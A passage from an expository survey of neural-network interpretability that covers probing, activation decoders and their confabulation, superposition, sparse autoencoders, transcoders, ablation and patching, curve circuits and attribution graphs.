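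Brain-scan vectors are much cruder than a network's activations. Each voxel pools the activity of a very large number of nerve cells, the signal is noisy, and nobody can show a person the same picture a million times. Decoding may fail even though the information is there, because the scanner can't resolve the scale at which it is carried. Successful decoding raises the same question as a successful probe.

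### Information present and information used

A decoder can find information that the system doesn't use. Suppose that in the two-unit code, the next layer contains a single unit, which computes u₁ + u₂. That sum depends only on redness, so roundness doesn't affect the output, even though a linear probe can still read roundness perfectly from u₁ − u₂.

Some of the information that can be decoded from brain activity does not seem to affect what people do. In *Only Some Spatial Patterns of fMRI Response Are Read Out in Task Performance*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) could decode an object's category both from early visual areas and from a later area that responds to objects. Only in the later area was the pattern stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake, which suggests that their answers did not depend on the pattern in the early areas.

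In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue against an inference that many such experiments had relied on, which they call the *decoder's dictum*. It holds that if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier can exploit information that the brain does not use. Defenders of the dictum point out that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, since a downstream nerve cell could compute a weighted sum. This shows that some part of the brain could read the information, but not that any part does. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend linking the decoded patterns to behaviour, for example by checking whether people respond faster when the pattern is clearer.

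The last hidden layer of a network can be decoded with the network's own output weights, which define the weighted sums that the output units receive. Bullinaria switched to these weights after giving up on fitting projections, and each of the 38 sounds then had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. This method doesn't work for earlier layers, because their activity passes through further layers before it reaches the output. For those layers, a researcher has to change the activity and observe the effect.

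### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the part or pattern inside the system that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. A decoder links the two. In the two-unit code, one of the diagonal directions is the vehicle and redness is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both, and so confuse what a network represents with where it represents it.

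Researchers use a probe's weights to identify a direction in the network's activity that may carry information, and the labels in its training set to interpret what that direction represents. The interpretation can be wrong even if the network really uses the direction. For example, if someone trains a probe to detect wolves on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow, the probe may find a direction that the network uses to represent snow.

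A theory of content is meant to explain what would make the direction stand for wolves and not for snow. Harding (2023) turned the main ideas in this literature into three conditions for neural networks. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activity to get the property wrong. The third condition separates representing from correlating. When a husky in snow produces the activity, the network has made a mistake if the activity stands for wolves, but not if it stands for snow. So a researcher should test the probe on huskies in snow and wolves on grass, and check how the rest of the network treats them.

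The same problem affects experiments that delete information. One method is to remove every direction from which a linear probe can read a property, and then check whether behaviour changes. Harding argues that this fails to separate the intended content from confounding content. In the example, the deletion would remove both wolf and snow.

Other theories hold that content depends on a match between relations inside a system and relations outside it. NETtalk's tree is evidence of such a match, since similar sounds had similar activity patterns. But the tree alone does not show that the network used this similarity.

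These distinctions have changed experiments on language models. In two 2023 studies, researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and one of the studies described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state which carries information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it as one. Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded with new datasets and interventions meant to show that the directions they had found do affect the model's answers.

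### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can predict only the property it was trained to predict. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer free-form questions about them in ordinary English. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder reduces the activations to a few active concepts without access to the question, and a language model then answers the question using only those concepts.

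Training such decoders requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and others at the AI company Anthropic avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description z of an activation vector h. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average of

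‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. A sparse autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct activations, but it passes them through a list of learned features instead of a paragraph of text. For the three Claude models tested, the descriptions allowed the reconstructor to recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. They read like English because both models were first trained on summaries written by another language model. To test whether the descriptions were informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked questions with known answers and showed a grader only the descriptions. On one set of classification questions about text, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% during training.

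The descriptions also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

The same descriptions contained false claims at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a "substantial rate", and this rate did not fall with training. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true. Decoders that answer questions had similar trouble. The team also trained some of these and found that rewording a question could shift their scores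 by 10%.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four decoders that Anthropic had released. A language model using only the decoders' descriptions classified the source texts with 79.4 to 85.7% accuracy. Yet the source texts contradicted or did not support 76.3 to 92.6% of the claims in the descriptions. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, their own retrained version produced a description with three invented names instead.

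An automated judge produced these percentages, which measure agreement with the text. A claim about what the network was about to write might therefore be marked unsupported even if it is true of the network. This does not account for the invented names.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training reward. If h and R(z) both have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can reach is

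2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Imagine four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "left or right" is correct and rules out half of them, but left and right also average to zero, and the error is still 2. The verbaliser gets no reward for it. Lek and colleagues built a version that rewards descriptions for helping to recover the activation from a noisy copy. In three models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from between 78 and 84% to between 61 and 73%, while classification accuracy changed by less than a point.

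Even an accurate description of a network's activity may reveal nothing that the network's input doesn't already show. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison that serves as a control task. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a decoder trained to read the activations of the language model Llama 3 scored 0.64 on average, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the input text. With a second model, Ministral, the decoder scored 0.61 and the copy 0.68. In further experiments, the decoders' answers often reflected knowledge stored in the decoders themselves rather than in the model being decoded.

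Some decoders do better than this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) chose properties that a small model, Qwen3-8B, is bad at reporting, such as the native language of an essay's author. They asked Qwen about these properties in 32 wordings, and for almost all of them it answered more accurately from the decoder's descriptions of its activations than from the essay. The activations therefore held information that Qwen did not report when asked directly, although a much stronger model could infer most of it from the text.

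Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. With longer training, the descriptions also got worse at revealing how Qwen was solving a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

Another of their tests came close to measuring what the network uses. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, and then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the description whether the square had caused the mistake. To find out whether it had, they removed the square and ran Qwen again. The scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information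 about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

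## Finding units of description when each neuron does several jobs

A probe requires researchers to choose a property in advance. To discover what a network represents without doing so, they need to divide its activity into units that each mean one thing. *Neurons*, the network's own units and the obvious candidates, often mean more than one thing.

### Neurons with several meanings

In InceptionV1, the image network with the curve detectors, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four is present. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

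A neuron can be polysemantic merely because the features lie along directions other than the neuron's own, as in the two-unit code for redness and roundness. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the harder case, *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features can share two units if their directions lie at 120 degrees to one another:

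d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the strengths of the three features, the activity of the two units is

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃

All three features change the first unit, so it is polysemantic. The next layer can try to read feature 1 by taking the weighted sum d₁·h. The product of any two different directions is −0.5, so the result is

d₁·h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

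If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. These false readings are called *interference*. A threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero removes them, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The readout for the third is −1, which the threshold turns into zero. The next layer therefore receives the right two features at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and both units are at zero, as they are when no feature is active.

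So the code works when few features are active at once. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs with any feature have only one. If each occurs in half of all inputs, the figure is 43%. Many features of text and images are rare, or *sparse*. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

A layer of n units has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, and any two of these interfere only slightly.

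### When training produces superposition

To find out whether networks learn such codes, Elhage and colleagues trained small ones to squeeze a list of features x into fewer units and then recover it:

h = Wx and x′ = f(Wᵀh + b)

Here f is the threshold at zero, and Wᵀ is the table W with rows and columns swapped. In one experiment, a network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two units. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

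Without the threshold, the networks never stored more features than they had units, because interference would have added more error than storing the extra features removed. The threshold keeps negative interference from causing error as long as only one feature is active.

This shows that superposition can arise through training, though Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much would carry over to real networks. Computing with superposed features takes more neurons than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. The number of outputs can therefore grow no faster than about the square of the number of neurons, while the number of storable features can grow exponentially.

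Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules it out, and individual neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a network that has a single on–off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own right answer. Its average error is measured by −log of the probability it gives to that answer. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network is certain in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so the error is

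¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This result persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to build language models with readable neurons and to look for features in ordinary trained models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Its *encoder* turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations:

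zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature i, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Its *decoder* then tries to rebuild h by adding up one direction per feature:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each dᵢ has length 1, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

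The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero for any input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways, because there are more directions than neurons. Some newer designs drop this term and instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active.

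In the triangle, an autoencoder could use the three directions for both encoding and decoding, with its constants at zero. When only feature 1 is active, it gives z = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds h perfectly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds h at only half its length, so the squared error is 0.25.

A more elaborate search could do better, since only one combination of at most two of the directions, in positive amounts, produces that h. But finding the sparsest combination is very hard in general, and Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful search might recover features that the network can't access. An encoder does roughly the same kind of calculation as a layer of the network.

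Training gives each feature a direction but no description, so a person or a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes one. The passages need to include some that activate it weakly, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest responses. To test the description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

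### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096.

One author rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored different levels of activity separately, giving 412 scores in all, according to how well a single explanation fitted. A score above 8 meant that the item was fairly easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The difference is large, though it rests on one person's judgment. The automated tests also favoured features. When the language model Claude used the labels to predict which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features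 and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Its direction involved at least 27 neurons, and none of the 512 neurons corresponded to it on its own, so a search through single neurons would have missed it. Setting the feature to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic text.

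They also trained a second network from different random starting weights. It too had a feature for Arabic script, and the two features' activities had a correlation of 0.91. Across all features, the median correlation with the closest match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Like the matching trees in NETtalk, this is evidence against the claim that networks with the same knowledge need not have anything in common, provided the comparison is between directions rather than units.

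Other teams have since trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). In that paper's own experiments, the autoencoders had 73,728 features per layer even for Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small language model. Nobody can read through that many, so researchers depend on automated scores, and much of the recent criticism concerns what those scores measure.

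### What the features leave out

An autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly. To measure how much this matters, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with its reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. The version with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement that the layer normally provides, and a version with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

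The missing part may consist of rare features rather than random noise. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of such features, so that each further gain in accuracy takes more of them than the last. If so, the features left out could include one for an unusual but dangerous request. An explanation built from the remaining features would then fail where it was most needed, even if its average score were high.

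The missing part also matters when detecting a known property. With labelled examples, researchers can fit a linear probe directly to the activations, and the probe can use information that the reconstruction loses. Linear probes are therefore a simple baseline against which to compare features. Korznikov and colleagues list *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study in probing, among the papers that found poor generalisation across tasks, and cite two others in which sparse autoencoders performed poorly in practical applications.

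The best reply is that probes and autoencoders have different purposes. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for some of the features that Bricken and colleagues found. One responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, but only when the string encoded readable text. They found it without needing a label. This is a reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but not to detect something a probe already detects well.

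### Feature splitting

The number of features an autoencoder finds depends on how many the researcher allows. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 with an autoencoder of 512 features, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. They called this *feature splitting*. In one of the larger autoencoders, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

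Some of the splits follow real differences in what the network does. Of the three base64 features, one responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature lowered the predicted probability of another digit coming next, which is correct because the model's tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues suggest that small autoencoders summarize the network's features and larger ones add detail, like maps at different scales.

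The training formula can also lead the autoencoder to learn features that the network doesn't have. Suppose that features 1 and 2 in the triangle often occur together. Rebuilding d₁ + d₂ exactly from the original directions requires an activation of 1 for each feature, which adds a penalty of 2λ. A fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), rebuilds the same vector on its own with a penalty of only λ. An autoencoder with room for a fourth feature could lower its training loss by learning "1 and 2 together", although the network stores only three features.

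A researcher who finds 16,384 features in a network cannot conclude that the network has 16,384 parts. A more detailed list of features is not necessarily more accurate than a shorter one, and several lists may describe the network equally well.

### Known features and random directions

In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the results. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made up 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time to produce artificial activations. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

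When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features; one of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which allows exactly 20 active features for each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. The fourth type found 43% of the features, while the others found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

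The fourth type succeeded on the first version of the task, so the other three didn't fail there for lack of information. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. But the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in language, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how many features a typical autoencoder misses in a real model.

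Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models by preventing parts of the autoencoders from learning. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and it scored as well or better on making targeted changes to the model's answers. For one type of autoencoder, this version explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85% after full training.

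These directions were only partly random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left a component of up to 0.6 that training could choose freely. When the directions were fixed, the share of variation explained fell to 58%, and the score for targeted changes fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. Learning the directions therefore helps, but some common scores barely reflect this. Even with fixed directions, the best single feature for detecting a concept such as sentiment could do as well as one from a fully trained autoencoder, because among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

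Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They suggest that new designs should have to beat these partly random versions by a clear margin.

### Autoencoders on random networks

A related check randomises the network instead of the autoencoder, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of them with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, although a random network can't do anything useful with language.

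The researchers suggest that the structure comes from the text. Most words and topics are rare, and a random network may largely preserve this sparse pattern. An autoencoder could then find a feature for the word "file" even in an untrained network. The scores dropped to about chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

Bricken and colleagues had anticipated this problem and shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the features they then found responded to single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone does. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference between trained and random networks in their smaller models. Even in the large models, the two kinds of network differed in a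 way that the average label score does not capture. The features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Another reply is that autoencoders are trained only on activations, without information about how the rest of the network uses them. If a feature for Arabic script also turns out to make Arabic tokens more likely, it can't be just a pattern in the input. This is good evidence for features that someone has tested individually, such as the one for Arabic, but not for the thousands that have only an automated label.

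### Transcoders

Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would describe only a network's state at one point, without showing how a layer turns one state into the next. A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. If L(h) is the layer's output and T(h) is the transcoder's, training minimises

‖L(h) − T(h)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Each feature then stands for a small step in the calculation. It becomes active when the input has a certain property, and it adds a certain direction to the output. Researchers can connect these steps across layers to trace how the network reaches an answer.

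But a transcoder still replaces the layer, and could produce the same output in a different way, like the explanation that adds b and c first when the network adds a and b first. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that it is hard to relate a transcoder's features to the network's own weights. That makes it difficult to work out which weights to change to repair the network, or to predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. They also report feature splitting in transcoders.

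### Dividing up the weights

The alternative is to divide the weights themselves into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) does this by writing each table of weights as a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_k v_kᵀ

Each part measures how much of the direction v is present in the input and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. The method can use more parts than the table has rows or columns, so it can handle superposition. An earlier version needed far more memory because each part was as large as the whole network.

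A table of weights can be divided into parts in endlessly many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues look for simple parts that add up to the original weights. For any one input, as few parts as possible should be needed, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged.

The small network with weights (3, 1), which stores one memory for the cue (1, 1) and another for (1, −1), shows how these requirements narrow the choice. Two ways of dividing its weights are

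(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1) and (3, 1) = (3, 0) + (0, 1)

The first division is better because each cue needs only one of its parts, rather than both as in the second. It separates the two memories even though each memory is spread over both weights. If this worked for large networks, one could often say which stored facts contributed to an answer, something Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense.

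A real network has too many combinations of parts to test them all. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* removes random combinations during training. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the removals that do the most damage, which is a stricter test. If these removals don't change the output, there is less reason to suspect that a part judged unnecessary was doing something.

They applied their method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that the parts they found were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder's features and split less when the researchers allowed more of them. Some parts spanned several *attention heads*, the built-in components that move information between tokens, so treating each head as a unit would have divided those parts. In one test, the researchers used what they had learned to rewrite by hand some of the weights the model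 uses to predict words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

So far these results come from the method's own developers, on a model less than a twentieth the size of GPT-2 XL. The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that without such modularity there would be no separate parts to find.

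## Testing causes by changing the network from inside

Researchers can't tell from a readable list of features which of them produced a given output, so they change activations while the network is running and observe the effect on the output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, *activation patching* overwrites an activation with its value from another input, and *steering* pushes the activity in a chosen direction. All three methods carry out the first half of Craver's two-way test, which is to intervene on a part and observe the whole.

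### Copying one value from another run

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the same network. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The third repeats the altered prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the value stored in the first run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

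To measure the effect, let D be the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", using the scores (*logits*) that it computes before turning them into probabilities. The share of the difference that patching restores is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_clean − D_altered)

If D is 4 on the clean run, 0 on the altered run and 3 after patching, the share is 3/4, or 75%. A program can repeat this for every component and list the ones with the largest shares. The shares need not add up to 100%, so a component that restores 75% is not necessarily responsible for three quarters of the difference between the clean and altered runs.

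The result also depends on the altered input. In the two-unit code, a red thing gives the activity (0.71, 0.71) and a round thing gives (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the network's output is redness, (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and the clean input is the red thing. If the altered input is the round thing, copying u₂ restores 100% of the difference and copying u₁ restores nothing, because u₁ is the same for both inputs. If the altered input is neither red nor round, both units start at zero, and copying either one restores 50%. Both results are correct, but each applies only to its own pair of inputs. Similarly, the Colosseum prompt can't reveal components that respond to any famous landmark, because those components respond the same way to both prompts.

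### Removing a value or adding one

The simplest ablation sets an activation to zero, which can do more than remove information. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it, leaving a number between −1 and 1. Setting the unit to zero makes the result −10, which never occurred in training. If the network's output then gets much worse, this doesn't show that the information in the unit was important.

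*Mean ablation* sets the unit to its average over many inputs, which removes only the variation. But the average can be a value the unit rarely or never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on half the inputs and at 10 on the other half has an average of 5 but is never at 5. *Resample ablation* copies the unit's activation from another input, so the value is one the unit really takes, although its combination with the other units' values may still be new.

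The way researchers disrupt a network can affect published results. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one instead. The effect of restoring activations peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the original result was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

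Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise breaks the mechanism under study. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". One of its attention heads helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. When they added noise to the second "John", patching made this head look harmful. The head had largely stopped attending to the first "John", so they were no longer testing it as it normally works. Neither problem appeared when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". They call this evidence tentative, but recommend replacement because it gives the network inputs of a familiar kind.

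Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to a layer's activity:

h′ = h + αd

In the two-unit code, adding (0.71, 0.71) to the activity for a round thing gives (1.41, 0), which is the activity for something both red and round, so the next layer will treat the thing as red. Adding ten times as much (α = 10 instead of 1) gives the units values that no real input would produce, and the output may be nonsense. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the network ordinarily uses it. Similarly, Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers that had little to do with recalling it.

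### When another part can do the job

In a distributed system, several parts may each produce the same output on their own. Suppose the output is 4 if at least one of two units is on, and 0 otherwise. Both units are on in the clean run and off in the altered run. Removing either unit from the clean run leaves the output at 4, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tests the units one at a time would conclude that neither is involved.

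| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, one unit removed | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Altered run, one unit copied in | 4 (100% restored) | 0 (0% restored) |
| Altered run, both copied in | 4 (100% restored) | 4 (100% restored) |

Ablating single units misses those that can replace each other, and patching single units into the altered run misses those that only work together. Doing both distinguishes the two cases, but larger groups are harder to test. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs, and ablating every pair would still miss three units that can each do the same job.

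In this example the spare unit is active all along, but some parts of language models change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without *dropout*, which switches off units at random during training and so could be expected to create some redundancy. The paper also describes a second effect in late layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its score less. This offsets part of the ablation's effect, even though no other part has taken over the ablated part's job.

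*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head is ablated, using Pythia-1B and a million tokens of text. It compared what a head directly adds to the right token's score with how far the score falls when the head is ablated. If the head adds 2 and the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up 1.5. For each head, the researchers averaged this over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest, to avoid measuring noise. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but it was imperfect, and ablating them usually still lowered the score slightly but noticeably.

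A small effect of ablation is therefore poor evidence that a part was idle. Stich raised this problem of backup causes with the Clouseau example. In a network, a researcher can partly solve it by holding all the later parts at their values from the clean run and then removing the head. The change in the output then measures what the head contributed directly when the network was intact, but leaves out what it contributed through the later parts.

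### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

Single interventions show that a part matters but not how it works with others. To find out how parts work together, researchers look for a *circuit*, a set of units or features and their connections that they believe carries out one task. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 is still among the most thoroughly studied examples.

*Curve Detectors*, the project's first article on the subject, concerns ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. As one neuron's response fades, another's begins. Many of the photographs that excite neuron 379 most strongly show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The researchers tested this by drawing plain curves, some of which raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles excited it less, though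 its response was stronger the rounder they were.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. Images that activated it strongly nearly always contained a curve at the right orientation. But strong responses are rare, and many images with weak responses had no obvious curve. If each image is weighted by how much it activates the neuron, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's activity. The article attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. That may be right, but it makes it harder to refute the claim that the neuron detects only curves. The detectors are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the response by several standard deviations.

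In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons. A curve is roughly a chain of short lines, each turned slightly from the last. An arch, for example, has a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right. The neuron for arches has positive weights from detectors for each of these lines in the matching position. The other curve neurons have much the same weights, rotated, so anyone who understands one largely understands all ten.

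To test this account, the researchers rebuilt the circuit in a blank network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, from simple edge detectors up to curve detectors. The program used the principles the researchers had found, without copying or training any weights. When both networks were shown drawn curves of various sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the original ones. They worked less well with colour and texture.

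Rebuilding the curve detectors shows that the account is complete enough to produce them. This alone does not show that InceptionV1 works the same way, because different mechanisms can give similar responses. The evidence that it does comes from InceptionV1's own weights, which the researchers had read before they wrote the program. Finding out what the network uses curves for requires an intervention on the original network. Olah reports such an intervention on a different set of neurons. When the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

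The preferred orientations of the ten known curve neurons leave gaps, two of them large. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found curve detectors missing from the original set. These detectors are directions spread over several neurons, including some that had seemed uninterpretable. Ablating the ten neurons would therefore probably not remove everything the layer represents about curves.

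### Building an attribution graph

Nobody could read the weights of a large language model by hand in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a partly automatic method that a team at Anthropic developed. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that were active for one prompt and how strongly each affected the others.

The team first trains a transcoder to imitate the layers of the model that process each token separately. In this version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the lists of feature activations at each layer, the estimate for the output of layer k is

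ŷ_k = D₁ₖz₁ + D₂ₖz₂ + … + Dₖₖzₖ

where the table Dⱼₖ holds what the features at layer j add at layer k. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the transcoder had 30 million features. Putting the transcoder in place of the original layers gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement model chose the same next token in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original had been right but not very confident.

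That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the team corrects the replacement model for each prompt. They add the difference between the transcoder's estimate and the layer's real output as an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between which tokens, at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features get wrong.

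With these parts fixed, the effect of one active feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The effects on a feature add up to its total input. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature adds 2 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the total is 4.5. The graph does not explain input from an error node, because nothing in the graph leads into error nodes.

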